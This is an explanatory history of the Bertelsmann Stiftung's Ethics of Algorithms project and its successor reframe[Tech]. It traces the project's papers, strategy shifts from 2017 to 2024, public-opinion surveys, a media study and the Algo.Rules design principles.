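# From "Ethics of Algorithms" to reframe[Tech]: the history of a Bertelsmann Stiftung project

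## The foundation and the start of the project in 2017

In 2017 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, launched Ethics of Algorithms (*Ethik der Algorithmen*), a project on the social consequences of software that prepares or makes decisions about people. The foundation narrowed the project's focus in January 2020. On 6 September 2022, reframe[Tech] – Algorithmen fürs Gemeinwohl (Algorithms for the Common Good) succeeded it, and the foundation revised the new project's strategy in July 2024. "Common good" is used here as a standard for judging technology. Technology meets this standard if it serves society as a whole and not only its makers or owners.

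### The foundation and the company

Reinhard Mohn, the entrepreneur who turned his family's publishing house in Gütersloh into the international media group Bertelsmann, founded the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977. In 1993 he transferred the majority of the company's share capital to the foundation. Foundations still hold about four fifths of the capital and the Mohn family holds the rest, while a separate management company controls the votes at the general meeting. Brigitte Mohn chairs the Bertelsmann Stiftung's executive board, Christoph Mohn sits on its board of trustees, and Liz Mohn is an honorary member of that board.

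This arrangement has long had critics. The journalist Thomas Schuler argued in his book *Bertelsmannrepublik Deutschland* (2010) that the foundation makes policy without a democratic mandate, and that its tax privileges benefit the company and the family. The foundation's position, which it repeats in its June 2026 brochure *Menschen bewegen. Zukunft gestalten*, is that it is independent and nonpartisan, and that policy makers and society have the final say on its proposals. This partly answers the criticism about the mandate but does little to address the one about who benefits from the tax privileges.

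The same brochure lists 337 staff, total expenditure of €76 million and €2.1 billion spent on nonprofit work since 1977. It gives the number of current projects as 40 on one page and 35 on another. The foundation starts and designs its own projects. An idea must first pass a check for public benefit, relevance and transferability. After research and talks with experts, it needs approval from the management team, the executive board and the trustees. Projects run for the medium term so that the foundation can react to new problems. A change of focus after three years is therefore fairly normal and only weak evidence that the foundation changed its mind.

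### Algorithmic decision-making and participation

Software that screens job applicants is an example of what the project was about. In *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people", 2018), the social scientist Julia Krüger and the project's manager Konrad Lischka imagine a Firm X that trains such software on data about its current employees. The software selects a fixed number of candidates for interview, choosing those who most resemble the most successful 20 per cent of employees.

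In this case, the algorithm is only the set of rules that turns applications into a ranking. The algorithmic system also includes the data, the model and a measurable proxy for "success". Krüger and Lischka use "algorithmic decision-making" for all of this plus the managers who chose the goal, the personnel officer who follows or overrules the ranking, whoever evaluates the results, and the rejected candidate's means of complaint.

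The wide definition matters because Firm X's software can work as intended and still do harm, and someone who inspected only the code would find nothing wrong. If managers used to favour people of a certain background, the top 20 per cent will reflect that, and the software will very probably go on selecting the same sort of person. Deleting origin or gender from the data is not enough, since a postcode often carries much of the same information.

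Firm X's candidates stand to lose participation (*Teilhabe*). *Calculated participation* (Vieth and Wagner 2017), the English edition of the project's second paper, renders the term as "opportunities to be part of society". Krüger and Lischka distinguish political participation, an equal part in democratic decisions, from social participation, fair access to such things as education, work, housing and health care. Software can widen or narrow this access. Krüger and Lischka cite a German study in which candidates with German names needed an average of five applications to get an interview, and those with Turkish names needed seven. A system that ignored names could reduce this gap.

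The project drew a practical rule from the concept: the more a system can affect participation, the more closely someone should examine it. Vieth and Wagner proposed judging that effect by whether the system assesses people, how much power its operator has, how much depends on the result and how many people it reaches. A spelling checker scores low on all of these.

### A lunch talk and a small team

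On 22 November 2016, Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, gave a lunch talk at the foundation. In *Algorithmen und Teilhabe*, Zweig (2016) asked when algorithms endanger democracy and where they enable or prevent participation. One of her examples was an algorithm from Oregon that predicts which offenders will commit new crimes. Given one person who will reoffend and one who will not, it ranks the reoffender as the higher risk in 72 of 100 pairs. Courts, however, do not decide about people in pairs. Zweig showed that if 200 of 1,000 offenders will reoffend and a court treats the 200 highest-ranked as dangerous, then with a ranking of roughly this quality, half of those 200 will not reoffend.

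If a court imprisons someone because of such a forecast, that person also has no way to disprove it. Zweig proposed an independent inspection body, an "Algorithmen TÜV" after the German organisations that test cars, and leaflets on risks and side effects like those in medicine packets. The first of the project's papers puts the forecast that nobody can disprove at the top of its list of problems. The inspection body and the leaflet reappear in the project's papers in 2018, and Zweig herself wrote the fourth paper. This overlap shows that the ideas had reached the foundation some months before the first paper came out, but not that the talk led to the project.

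Two members of the foundation's digitalization task force, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Lischka, were responsible for the early work. Müller-Eiselt had co-written a book on digital education. Lischka had joined the foundation in 2016, after working as deputy head of the internet desk at the news site Spiegel Online and then as an adviser on digital society in the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia. Carla Hustedt came later and also spoke for the project abroad. DWIH New York's page *Bertelsmann Stiftung* describes an event at which she called for legally and financially stronger watchdogs and more competence among policy makers.

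From its first year the project also ran a blog, algorithmenethik.de. One early post was about Australian software that checked welfare payments and assigned false debts to 20,000 people. Another, by the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz, was a polemic about catching terrorists with a dice-throwing chimpanzee.

Müller-Eiselt and Lischka stated the founding idea in their preface to the first paper, *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* ("When machines judge people"; Lischka and Klingel, 2017). They wrote that what makes sense for society, not what is technically possible, must guide the design of such systems. The foundation repeated this sentence almost unchanged on its English project page, *Ethics of Algorithms*, alongside the aim of more participation for all.

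This is hard to disagree with on its own, but the preface makes it more contentious by raising the question of whether to use a system at all, as well as how. Where a society has decided to share a risk, software must not be used to shift that risk back to individuals. Even a perfectly accurate forecast by a health insurer of who will fall ill could fail this test.

### Nine needs for action

Lischka and his co-author Anita Klingel published the first paper in May 2017 as a provisional working paper, under a free licence so that others could build on it. They examined nine cases and identified one need for action from each, but acknowledged that real systems often have several of the faults at once.

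| Need for action | Reason | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Make forecasts falsifiable | A system that can detect only some of its errors may end up confirming itself | Reoffending forecasts in US courts |
| Ensure proper use | Institutions may use a system quite differently from what its developers intended | Crime forecasts about individuals |
| Find a suitable way to act on the problem | One efficient step can hide the fact that the means as a whole are inadequate | Forecasts of lead poisoning |
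| Measure concepts correctly | Poverty or inequality is hard to turn into a number | Poverty maps from satellite images |
| Evaluate comprehensively | Use spreads faster than debate about whether it is appropriate | Automatic face recognition |
| Preserve a diversity of systems | A few systems can dominate a field, and people cannot avoid them | Online personality tests for job applicants |
| Make independent checks possible | Secrecy rules out an informed debate about fairness | Allocation of university places in France |
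| Heed social interactions | Effects depend on the whole setting, even when use is limited | Crime forecasts for places |
| Prevent use for other purposes | Scores that are easy to obtain invite unsuitable uses | Credit scoring in the US |

The job tests make the best introduction because they illustrate two of the needs at once. Kyle Behm, an American engineering student who had worked in supermarkets, was looking for a part-time job after successful treatment for bipolar disorder. Seven employers turned him down for minimum-wage jobs after similar online personality tests. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but these vary from one recruiter to another, so one of the seven might have given him a chance. When many employers buy their tests from a few suppliers, a single flaw can shut a person out of a whole segment of the labour market.

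The flaw also tends to go uncorrected. If Behm took a job elsewhere and rose to branch manager, none of the seven employers would investigate why its test result had been wrong. A firm notices when it has hired a bad employee, but never finds out that it rejected a good one. Lischka and Klingel call this asymmetric learning, and they consider it worse in court, where a high risk score can lead to prison, prison can make reoffending more likely, and the reoffending then makes the score look accurate.

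The French case is about secrecy. In 2015 a state system called Admission Post-Bac assigned about 740,000 school leavers to more than 11,000 courses. A pupils' organisation, Droits des lycéens, asked for the code in January 2016. After several lawsuits, the education ministry supplied it in October, printed on paper and without an explanation of the variables. When a course had too many applicants, the system gave priority to those from the same school district. This favoured people who could afford to live near Paris, where the elite universities are.

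The nine cases show how harm can arise, but not how often it does. Lischka and Klingel found no independent test of the job-screening software, and their argument about prison sentences is hypothetical. Most of the cases are American. In Germany, only 6 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies used computerised selection in 2016, although four in ten jobseekers in the same study said they had come across it. Lischka and Klingel saw this lag as an opportunity, because Germany could still decide how it wanted to use such systems. They also described opportunities alongside the risks. Software applies the same criteria to everyone and does so consistently, but it applies a mistaken criterion just as reliably.

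Their conclusion stresses the need for independent checks. The public could debate these systems only because journalists, auditors and a pupils' organisation had spent time and money investigating them, and the authors thought it wrong to depend so heavily on a few such bodies. Later that year the foundation paid for some of this work itself. AlgorithmWatch (2017), a nonprofit that monitors automated decisions, put the total from the two foundations at a "mid-six-digit sum" in *AlgorithmWatch has been awarded funding by Bertelsmann Stiftung and Hans Böckler Foundation*. Zweig was one of AlgorithmWatch's four founders. Another, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, reviewed the project's 2018 paper before publication. The field was small, and the project was funding some of the people whose judgement it relied on.

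### Four tasks

The May 2018 paper shifted the focus from faults to remedies. In it, Krüger and Lischka collected the proposals then under discussion and grouped them into four tasks.

One task is to make sure that a system pursues a fitting goal. New York used an algorithm to assign pupils to high schools, and in its first year the number of pupils without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000. The city's Independent Budget Office still had doubts, because the system satisfied the wishes of pupils and parents but sent pupils with weaker grades to weaker schools, which put poorer districts at a disadvantage. Krüger and Lischka think it is defensible either to fulfil preferences or to loosen the tie between background and education, so they want the people affected to have a say before anyone builds the system. They propose that developers document whose interests they weighed, and that operators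 publish an assessment of the likely consequences.

Checking and explaining systems is a separate task, because a system with a good goal can still be badly executed. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, the police were testing cameras that look for wanted people among some 160,000 passers-by a day. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for suspects, it raises about 1,600 false alarms a day. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more wanted people, so even setting a technical threshold involves a political choice. Remedies include outside audits, better documentation of data, a right to human review of decisions, and lawsuits by consumer associations on behalf of individuals.

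The call for a diversity of systems and operators addresses Kyle Behm's problem. Krüger and Lischka want public and nonprofit bodies to develop and run systems alongside companies. The state could open up training data, write standards into its tenders and support cooperatives and nonprofit firms. They cite the Wikimedia and Mozilla foundations as precedents. This part of the early framework comes closest to the project of 2022, and the later name, "Algorithmen fürs Gemeinwohl", was already in use. Knobloch's *Corporate Digital Responsibility* describes a joint project of that name by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, running until mid-2019, that was to derive design principles from case studies.

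The remaining task, supporting conditions, has no counterpart among the nine needs of 2017. It covers the law and the competence of the state and of individuals. For the state, Krüger and Lischka discuss a central agency that would observe and classify algorithmic systems and perhaps license them. For individuals, they want education, and they like a piece of software made by students at the University of Utah. The user plays a judge and sentences 50 fictional defendants. The software then shows which of the defendants' characteristics, including skin colour, it has learned to associate with the maximum sentence.

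Krüger and Lischka described the agency only as an "idea" and conceded that many of the proposals lacked detail and a body responsible for carrying them out. They advised trying several approaches in parallel and examining existing remedies first rather than rushing into regulation. In the preface, the foundation offered to support the development and testing of selected solutions and invited interested partners to come forward.

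## What the project said it would do: the strategies of 2020, 2022 and 2024

By the end of 2018 the project had collected far more remedies than a small team could pursue. A blog post of 27 January 2020 narrowed the list and, according to its title, Ethics of Algorithms would from then on concentrate on control, diversity and opportunities for the common good. The title is preserved in the URL of a link in the foundation's later announcement of the successor project, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Technology must be aligned with the common good* (2022). The closest source for the reasoning behind the choice is Müller-Eiselt's *Wir und die Algorithmen* (2020), the slides of a talk on 18 February.

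### January 2020: control, diversity and opportunities

Müller-Eiselt said the project aimed to help society use algorithmic processes for the common good. In his view, algorithms can make up for human weaknesses because they handle complexity, work fast and apply the same criteria to everyone. But they can also amplify human mistakes if someone sets a discriminatory goal, trains the system on skewed data or uses it wrongly.

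One slide applies the idea of the common good to a hospital that wants software to assign patients to beds. The goal could be full wards, the highest possible billing to insurers, the best care or the hospital's reputation. Müller-Eiselt held that programmers and data scientists should not be the ones to choose that goal.

Under Müller-Eiselt's proposal, the amount of control a system needs would depend on its reach, the structure of the market, its effect on participation and the damage it could do. He took his models from other fields, where the state approves medicines before they are sold, inspectors keep checking food, and investigators examine air accidents. To promote diversity, he wanted to prevent data monopolies, write suitable criteria into public tenders, fund projects for the common good and have mixed teams develop the software.

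The slides also call for public debate and for wider skills, including a federal centre for algorithmic competence. Neither debate nor skills was among the fields in the January title, so the project seems to have narrowed its own work but not its view of what society had to do. Of the four tasks that Krüger and Lischka had set out in 2018, checking systems and keeping them diverse stayed largely the same. The headline no longer included the choice of fitting goals or the supporting conditions, and it added opportunities.

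Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust* (2020), which the team sent to the European Commission that June, gives a better idea of what the three fields meant in practice. Most of its twelve recommendations for the EU's planned rules on AI concern control. The team asked for a ban on the most dangerous uses and no additional rules for the most harmless ones. It also wanted to close a gap in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 defines automated decisions narrowly, which leaves it unclear what protection people have when software only prepares a decision for a human, as at Firm X, where the personnel officer looks at a ranking and then picks the candidates.

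The team wanted existing oversight bodies and civil society watchdogs to have more money and expertise so that they could enforce the fundamental rights people already had, and it saw no need for new ones. It also wanted affected communities to be able to report how systems change their lives, because testing one algorithm's inputs and outputs misses the harm that arises when several systems interact.

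The last of the twelve recommendations covers both diversity and opportunities. The team warned of a "tendency toward monopolization" because a few large technology companies held most of the data and the best programmers. It asked the EU to promote diversity in the tech sector, build infrastructure for sharing data, and support nonprofits that develop AI for social purposes.

Opportunities were the least developed of the three fields at this point. In April 2020, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Blogparade* (2020), written by Viktoria Grzymek, invited readers to send in texts, videos and podcasts on how algorithms could contribute to public welfare. Grzymek also asked how to do this without falling for "technological solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that the right code can solve any social problem. The team probably did not yet have a programme, since it was asking the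 public such basic questions. A paper on allocating daycare places followed in 2021 as a worked example.

The January title and the February slides set no end date for this phase. It lasted a little over two and a half years.

### September 2022: a new name and two priorities

The announcement of 6 September 2022 marks the start of reframe[Tech], but its blog also contains posts from Ethics of Algorithms, which can make the new project look older than it is. One of them is the call for contributions of April 2020, which Grzymek signed for the Ethics of Algorithms team. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's catalogue page for the June 2020 paper dates Ethics of Algorithms from 2017 to 2022. The foreword to Fischer and Puschmann's *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (2021), a study of media coverage, assigns the study to the old project. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's list of blog posts dates a survey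 by Markus Overdiek and Julia Gundlach to 27 April 2022, more than four months before the announcement.

Gundlach wrote the announcement with Lajla Fetic. They thought the ethical debate had achieved a good deal, since companies and public authorities could no longer ignore their responsibility for the systems they used. In practice, though, the risks "often get brushed aside". They warned of "ethics washing", the adoption of ethical principles for show, and wanted "concrete and binding efforts" to put the principles into practice. They also complained that developers built key technologies almost exclusively for profit and efficiency, while uses in the public interest were neglected.

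Gundlach and Fetic aimed part of this criticism at the project's own allies. They wrote that many civil society groups stressed the risks of technology, while few people described a better digital future and how to get there. The groups often lacked the money and skills to try. The same criticism applies to much of the project's early work. Lischka and Klingel had derived all nine of their needs for action from things that go wrong.

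The team already held this view eleven months earlier, when Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Using algorithms to optimize the allocation of daycare slots* (2021) blamed the dominance of economic interests for a lack of "tangible positive examples" in the public interest. The paper also called for better conditions and funding for such projects. When the project took its new name, this argument became the justification for all of its work.

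Gundlach and Fetic had a more specific reason for turning to the state. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, which national governments would soon have to enforce. These governments were also using AI themselves, in hundreds of cases across the EU, most of them poorly documented. Authorities therefore needed to understand AI both as supervisors and as users, so Gundlach and Fetic made skills in the public sector and civil society part of both of their priorities for the next three years.

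Under the first priority, "Mitigating Algorithmic Risks", they planned four lines of work:

- The team would look for gaps in proposed regulation where the public interest was missing, survey approaches to AI governance across Europe and draft recommendations with experts.
- It would campaign for an AI transparency register in Germany, as the first of several instruments to make the state's use of technology easier to follow.
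- It would find out through surveys which skills public employees need, and build a self-assessment tool.
- It would commission workshops and psychological studies on how people work with software, since users may trust an automated decision too much or reject it without good reason.

The second priority, "Harnessing Potential for the Common Good", aimed to get useful systems built. The team would publish more papers like the one on daycare places and examine whether promising uses from other countries could work in Germany. It planned a fellowship programme in the welfare sector for civil society organisations. It would also continue developing The New New, a European fellowship whose first twelve projects had started in March 2021, and take part in the European AI Fund. The team would also ask people in the field what they most urgently needed and which changes were feasible.

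The plan is cautious compared with the call for "concrete and binding efforts". Most of the measures are studies, papers, surveys or campaigning. The self-assessment tool and the fellowships come closest to providing something directly to people outside the foundation. The June 2020 paper had already recommended the register, as a public list of all government systems with a significant effect on society, showing their suppliers, purposes and impact assessment results. In 2022 the idea moved up from half of the tenth recommendation to the first project of its kind, but the foundation could only campaign for it, because only the state can make a register of government systems binding.

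The announcement has separate passages for civil society and for policy makers and public administration. Its labels on the blog also name political decision-makers, public administration employees and public interest organisations, but the foundation last edited the post in August 2024 and may have added the labels then. The announcement presents companies mainly as part of the problem.

### July 2024: four missions

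The three-year plan was due to run until September 2025, but on 30 July 2024 Gundlach and a new co-author, Martin Hullin, replaced it with a plan for the following eighteen months. Their post, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Strategy update from reframe[Tech]* (2024), attributes the change to progress in AI. ChatGPT had come out twelve weeks after the 2022 announcement. Gundlach and Hullin wrote that the team had once had to explain why the technology mattered, and now had to make sure that people discussed anything other than generative AI.

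Gundlach and Hullin also named an opponent much more clearly. They argued that a few technology companies dominate public debate, research and the economic use of digital technology more than ever before, thanks to network effects, the sale of attention and the data they collect. Network effects make a service more useful, and harder to leave, as more people join it. Gundlach and Hullin cited forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $200 billion on AI in 2024, more than the annual economic output of each of 139 countries. They argued that this money is missing elsewhere and creates huge demand for energy and raw materials, while public and decentralised infrastructure remains a niche.

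The 2022 announcement had mentioned "power structures" only in passing. The paper of June 2020 had gone further by warning about monopolies, so concern about large companies was not new to the project. But in 2020 the team had asked the EU to support a greater variety of developers, whereas Gundlach and Hullin wanted public infrastructure and services as alternatives to the dominant companies. They considered this the only way to achieve data protection, transparency, equal access, sustainability and participation, but did little in the post to support such a strong claim. Regulation can also improve data protection and transparency at private companies, as they assume in one of their own missions.

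The first of the four missions is to strengthen this digital public infrastructure. The team had already worked on recommendation algorithms, which select what users of a platform see, and now planned to examine the data behind the large AI models on which other applications are built. Gundlach and Hullin wanted the infrastructure to be decentralised and have strong public support, not simply to be state-run. They considered it dangerous to let a few central actors, private or state, control critical infrastructure.

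The mission on public administration follows from this, because a state needs staff who understand technology if it is to set rules, invest and buy technology wisely. The first step in the 2022 plan was to investigate which skills were necessary. In the 2024 plan, the project promised easily accessible tools for acquiring them.

A third mission concerns the AI Act, which was due to be implemented by 2026. The Act sets one framework for all sectors, but Germany supervises sector by sector, so someone has to translate the common rules for authorities with quite different tasks. The team planned evaluations and opportunities for those involved to exchange ideas and experiment, aiming to make implementation user-friendly and less bureaucratic. The tone had changed noticeably since two years earlier, when Gundlach and Fetic set out to find places where draft rules neglected the public interest.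 The rules now existed, and the team was concerned with whether people could work with them.

The fourth mission is about the welfare state. Providers of elderly care, childcare and social counselling had little money to develop new tools with their staff and clients, and budget cuts were making this worse. Gundlach and Hullin also feared political consequences, because people who see little hope or control in their lives turn to extreme and simple answers. They therefore wanted welfare organisations to have more room to innovate, and wanted both politicians and the organisations to recognise the value of employing digital experts.

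Protection from algorithmic harm, one of the two main priorities in 2022, is not a separate mission in the new plan. Gundlach and Hullin still mention discrimination by AI systems, pollution and poor working conditions in the global south in their diagnosis. They do not mention the transparency register or the psychological studies in the post, and they do not explain whether the team had finished this work, given it up or continued it.

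### The common good before 2022

The project took the name reframe[Tech] – Algorithmen fürs Gemeinwohl in 2022, but the foundation had been using the idea of the common good in its digital work since at least 2017, when it ran a joint project with the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In the foreword to the resulting brochure, *Gemeinwohl im digitalen Zeitalter*, Müller-Eiselt and the think tank's Anna Wohlfarth complained that business interests dominated digital policy and that nonprofits were barely present in the debate. They held three workshops to help foundations, welfare organisations and consumer groups find a position of their own. The foreword ends by applying the founding idea of Ethics of Algorithms to digitalisation as a whole.

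In a paper for the brochure dated February 2017, Leonie Beining had already argued that the common good depended on infrastructure, by which she meant fibre-optic cables, affordable mobile data and net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all data alike. Infrastructure in the 2024 strategy means platforms and the data behind AI models, but the argument is similar: if private companies alone shape a system that everyone depends on, some people will lose out.

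The two foundations then ran the joint project whose name reframe[Tech] later adopted. Tobias Knobloch, who led it at the think tank, found the public debate about algorithms almost irrationally negative. His favourite counterexample was the traffic light. When one fails and police officers direct the cars, he argued, a jam always forms in some direction. He saw the greatest benefits where people are aware of algorithms' weaknesses and use them to prepare, support or evaluate human decisions instead of letting the algorithms decide alone.

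The project held workshops in 2018 on predictive policing, automated recruitment and health apps. Its closing paper, Beining's *Wie Algorithmen verständlich werden*, appeared in November 2019. In the foreword, Wohlfarth and Müller-Eiselt described an approach that looks at the opportunities of algorithmic systems without ignoring their risks. In January 2020, Ethics of Algorithms named "opportunities for the common good" as a field of its own. The two priorities of 2022 divide the work between opportunities and risks, much as the foreword did.

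Beining opens with an example of why good intentions are not enough for such a project. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had redesigned Boston's school bus routes and school hours. The plan was meant to shorten journeys, lower emissions, let older pupils start later and distribute times more fairly between rich and poor districts. The city had tried to keep the public informed, but the changes still took families completely by surprise. They demonstrated and started a petition, and the school authority dropped the plan. Beining concluded that operators must actively provide information about a system and present it so that the people affected can understand how the system may change their lives.

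The aim changed little between 2017 and 2022, but the foundation gave it more weight. The common good was first the subject of side projects with a partner, then one of three fields, and in 2022 it became the title of the main project and one of its two priorities. The larger break in the foundation's thinking came in 2024, when Gundlach and Hullin put the power of technology companies at the centre of their diagnosis.

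### The three statements compared

| | January 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Algorithms can offset human weaknesses or amplify human mistakes | Ethical debate has changed too little in practice, and public-interest uses lie idle | A few companies dominate digital technology, and public alternatives are rare |
| Priorities | Control, diversity, opportunities for the common good | Reducing risks, using potential for the common good | Public infrastructure, skills in administration, workable AI regulation, the welfare state |
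| Audience | Society at large and, by June, the European Commission | Policy makers, public administration, civil society | The same groups, with more attention to welfare organisations |
| Planned duration | None in the title or slides | Three years | Eighteen months |

The 2022 statement is the easiest to check against later events, because Gundlach and Fetic named specific products such as the self-assessment tool and the welfare fellowship. Several of the 2024 missions are harder to fail at, since almost any activity would count as helping to "foster a future-ready welfare state". The strategies are not good evidence of why the foundation changed course. Gundlach and Fetic judged the ethics debate as a whole. They mentioned Algo.Rules, a set of design rules, and the AI ethics label only as tools to build on, and did not ask whether anyone had used them.

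## What Ethics of Algorithms produced: surveys, a media study and practical tools

The Ethics of Algorithms team wanted a broad public debate, so it needed to know how much the public understood. It commissioned three surveys from the Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach, a German polling institute, and a study of how the media covered the subject. It also wrote rules for the people who build and use algorithmic systems, and looked for uses that serve the common good.

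### What people in Germany knew and thought

For the first survey, Allensbach interviewed 1,221 people aged 16 or over face to face between 5 and 18 January 2018. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Fischer and Petersen 2018) reports the results. For the follow-up, Allensbach interviewed 1,090 people in January 2022. The foundation published the findings that April in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt* (Overdiek and Petersen 2022).

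In both surveys, interviewers filled quotas for characteristics such as region, age and occupation instead of drawing names at random. Both reports give a margin of error of about three percentage points, though strictly such margins apply only to random samples. In 2022, Allensbach asked 523 people about "algorithms" and the other 567 about "artificial intelligence". Each figure on one of these terms therefore comes from only about half the sample, and a margin of four points would be more realistic for these figures.

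In 2018 the interviewers first asked people what the word "algorithm" brought to mind. Forty-five per cent had no clear answer, and only 12 per cent said something broadly correct, such as "a way to solve a problem". After hearing an explanation, 72 per cent remembered having come across the word. Ten per cent said they knew fairly precisely how algorithms work.

Fischer and Petersen also tested how firm people's views were. Half the respondents saw 16 cards describing uses of algorithms, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, before they said how much algorithms affected their lives. The other half saw the cards afterwards. Of those who saw the cards first, 61 per cent expected algorithms to strongly influence their lives in ten years' time, compared with 48 per cent of the others. The difference suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the subject before.

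The answers about control were unsettled too. Seventy-three per cent favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone, yet 57 per cent were happy for a computer to manage warehouse space on its own, so many people must have held both views. Fischer and Petersen describe most of the answers as spontaneous reactions.

Seventy-nine per cent of respondents preferred to have humans make decisions about them, and only 6 per cent preferred algorithms, but this question did not include the option of a human deciding with a computer's advice. When interviewers asked about particular uses and included that option, resistance was smaller but still considerable. Forty-nine per cent wanted no algorithm involved in preselecting job applicants, and 54 per cent wanted none in judging whether an offender will reoffend.

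Respondents with at least a rough idea of how algorithms work agreed more often, on average, with both favourable statements about them (42 per cent, against 31 per cent of all respondents) and critical ones (53 against 47 per cent). A better-informed public might therefore reject fewer systems outright but still demand strict control of them.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the term "algorithm" | 72% | 81% |
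| Said they knew at least roughly how algorithms work | 41% | 60% |
| Felt a strong influence of algorithms on their own lives | 27% | 29% |
| Saw more opportunities than risks | 18% | 21% |
| Saw more risks than opportunities | 36% | 36% |
| Associated algorithms with fair decisions | 20% | 15% |
| Would let a computer alone select the news they see online | 33% | 45% |
| Would let a computer alone recognise faces in public video surveillance | 36% | 51% |

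Over these four years, people became more familiar with algorithms and more willing to accept them, but hardly more certain whether algorithms do good or harm. Overdiek and Petersen found the increase for face recognition especially striking because the possible harm is so great, and they warned of uninformed acceptance.

They also found that people accept automation more readily in areas where they know it exists. This does not prove that knowledge leads to acceptance. Allensbach interviewed different people each time, so the surveys can show how the population changed but not what changed any one person's mind. Awareness of eleven specific uses rose by about ten points on average, but part of the rise may be due to the wording, because the 2018 question mentioned only algorithms and the 2022 question also mentioned artificial intelligence.

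The gap between educational groups matters most for participation. In 2022, 82 per cent of people with a university-entrance qualification or a degree said they knew at least roughly how algorithms work, compared with 28 per cent of those with the lowest school-leaving certificate. Since 2018, the share who knew little or nothing had fallen from 31 to 17 per cent in the better-educated group, but by only seven percentage points among those with the lowest certificate.

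Few respondents had noticed any harm. Ten per cent felt that a computer's decision had put them at a disadvantage, and 11 per cent knew someone who felt this way. Overdiek and Petersen write that 80 per cent had noticed nothing of the kind, but this figure combines the 63 per cent who said no with the 17 per cent who were undecided.

Overdiek and Petersen add that automated decisions have put most people at a disadvantage at some point, if only through a higher price in an online shop. Their data cannot confirm this, because respondents can report only what they have noticed. In ERGO's *Why an AI needs rules* (2021), an article from the insurance group's online magazine, Jessica Wulf of AlgorithmWatch says that people often do not know a system is involved and cannot compare their result with anyone else's. Kyle Behm was unusual in having several results to compare, since seven employers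 had turned him down after similar personality tests.

### Fifteen years of media coverage

If people know so little about algorithms from their own experience, what they read probably matters a good deal. Fischer and Puschmann therefore collected almost 18,000 texts on algorithms and AI from January 2005 to June 2020. About 13,000 came from national newspapers and magazines and the rest from specialist blogs and websites. They also included tweets from 605 German-speaking users interested in the subject.

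The researchers analysed the articles in two ways. They used software to find words that tend to appear together across all the articles and sort these into topics, which they then named. They kept the 18 topics that were about algorithms or AI. This method covers a lot of text but reveals little about an article's tone, so three people also read a random sample of 300 articles. They recorded whom each article quoted, which uses of algorithms or AI it described and whether its tone was positive or negative.

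Over the whole period, economic topics made up 42.5 per cent of the coverage, social and political topics 31.5 per cent and technical topics 26 per cent. Social and political topics fell behind technical ones only in the last two or three years. Of the 300 articles, 37 per cent quoted someone from business, 7 per cent a politician and 4 per cent someone from civil society. Opportunities dominated 42 per cent of the articles and risks 12 per cent. Only four articles dealt with education and two with energy or climate protection.

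Much of the decline in social and political topics comes from science and research, which Fischer and Puschmann count among them. In the early years, when there were few articles, many described research projects in fields such as physics or medicine. Later the competition between the US, China and Europe took up more space. The decline therefore doesn't mean that newspapers once wrote a lot about algorithms and democracy and then stopped. Fischer and Puschmann also count the topics "Google" and "Facebook" as economic, although an article about Facebook can be about privacy or elections.

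The figures on who gets quoted are stronger evidence of a narrow debate because they do not depend on how the researchers grouped the topics. In *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl*, Hustedt and Overdiek used these figures to argue that every minister and member of parliament should be able to talk about algorithms, including those the state uses, and should admit mistakes openly. They also argued that the blind spots in the coverage help explain the public's ignorance and unease.

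This could plausibly explain the ignorance, but it is harder to see how mostly positive reporting would make people uneasy. Perhaps readers distrust good news when it comes from the companies selling the product, but neither the media study nor the surveys tested this. The researchers analysed what journalists wrote, and Allensbach asked people what they thought but not what they had read.

### Algo.Rules

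The project's best-known tool is Algo.Rules, a set of nine rules that the foundation developed with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank. The team first meant them to be a professional code for programmers, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. Carla Hustedt told DWIH New York that the team changed its mind because, as at Firm X, mistakes and prejudice can also enter through the data, a system's goals and the way people interpret its results.

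According to Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, work on the rules began with a workshop in May 2018. One preparatory study looked at what makes professional codes successful. A second, Rohde's *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018), compared three existing sets of principles for algorithms, including the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute. Over the summer the team asked 40 experts for detailed comments. It held another workshop in the autumn and invited the public to contribute online at the end of the year. The rules came out in March 2019.

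| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strengthen competency | People who develop, run or decide on a system understand how it works and what effects it may have |
| Define responsibilities | A person or organisation answers for the effects and cannot shift the blame to the software, its users or those affected |
| Document goals and anticipated impact | Before using the system, those in charge record its aims, data and models and assess the likely effects |
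| Guarantee security | They test the system and protect it against attacks and manipulation |
| Provide labeling | People can tell when a decision or forecast comes from an algorithm |
| Ensure intelligibility | The operator explains the system in plain terms, and the developers check whether a simpler one would do |
| Safeguard manageability | Humans can oversee and change the system at all times; otherwise nobody should use it |
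| Monitor impact | The operator regularly reviews the effects, and outside bodies can audit them |
| Establish complaint mechanisms | Those affected can easily get an explanation and lodge a complaint |

The rules apply only to systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society. Among these, the rules follow Vieth and Wagner's principle that systems with greater influence need closer scrutiny.

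In its post on the launch, the Bertelsmann Stiftung stressed that the rules are formal criteria and "do not contain moral norms". It hoped this would make them usable in different cultures and as a basis for enforcing existing law. But an organisation can follow the rules and still pursue a bad goal. Firm X could document that it wants more employees like its current ones, tell applicants about the software, explain each rejection and answer every complaint. It would also have to consider the risk of discrimination, but the rules do not specify how much risk is too much.

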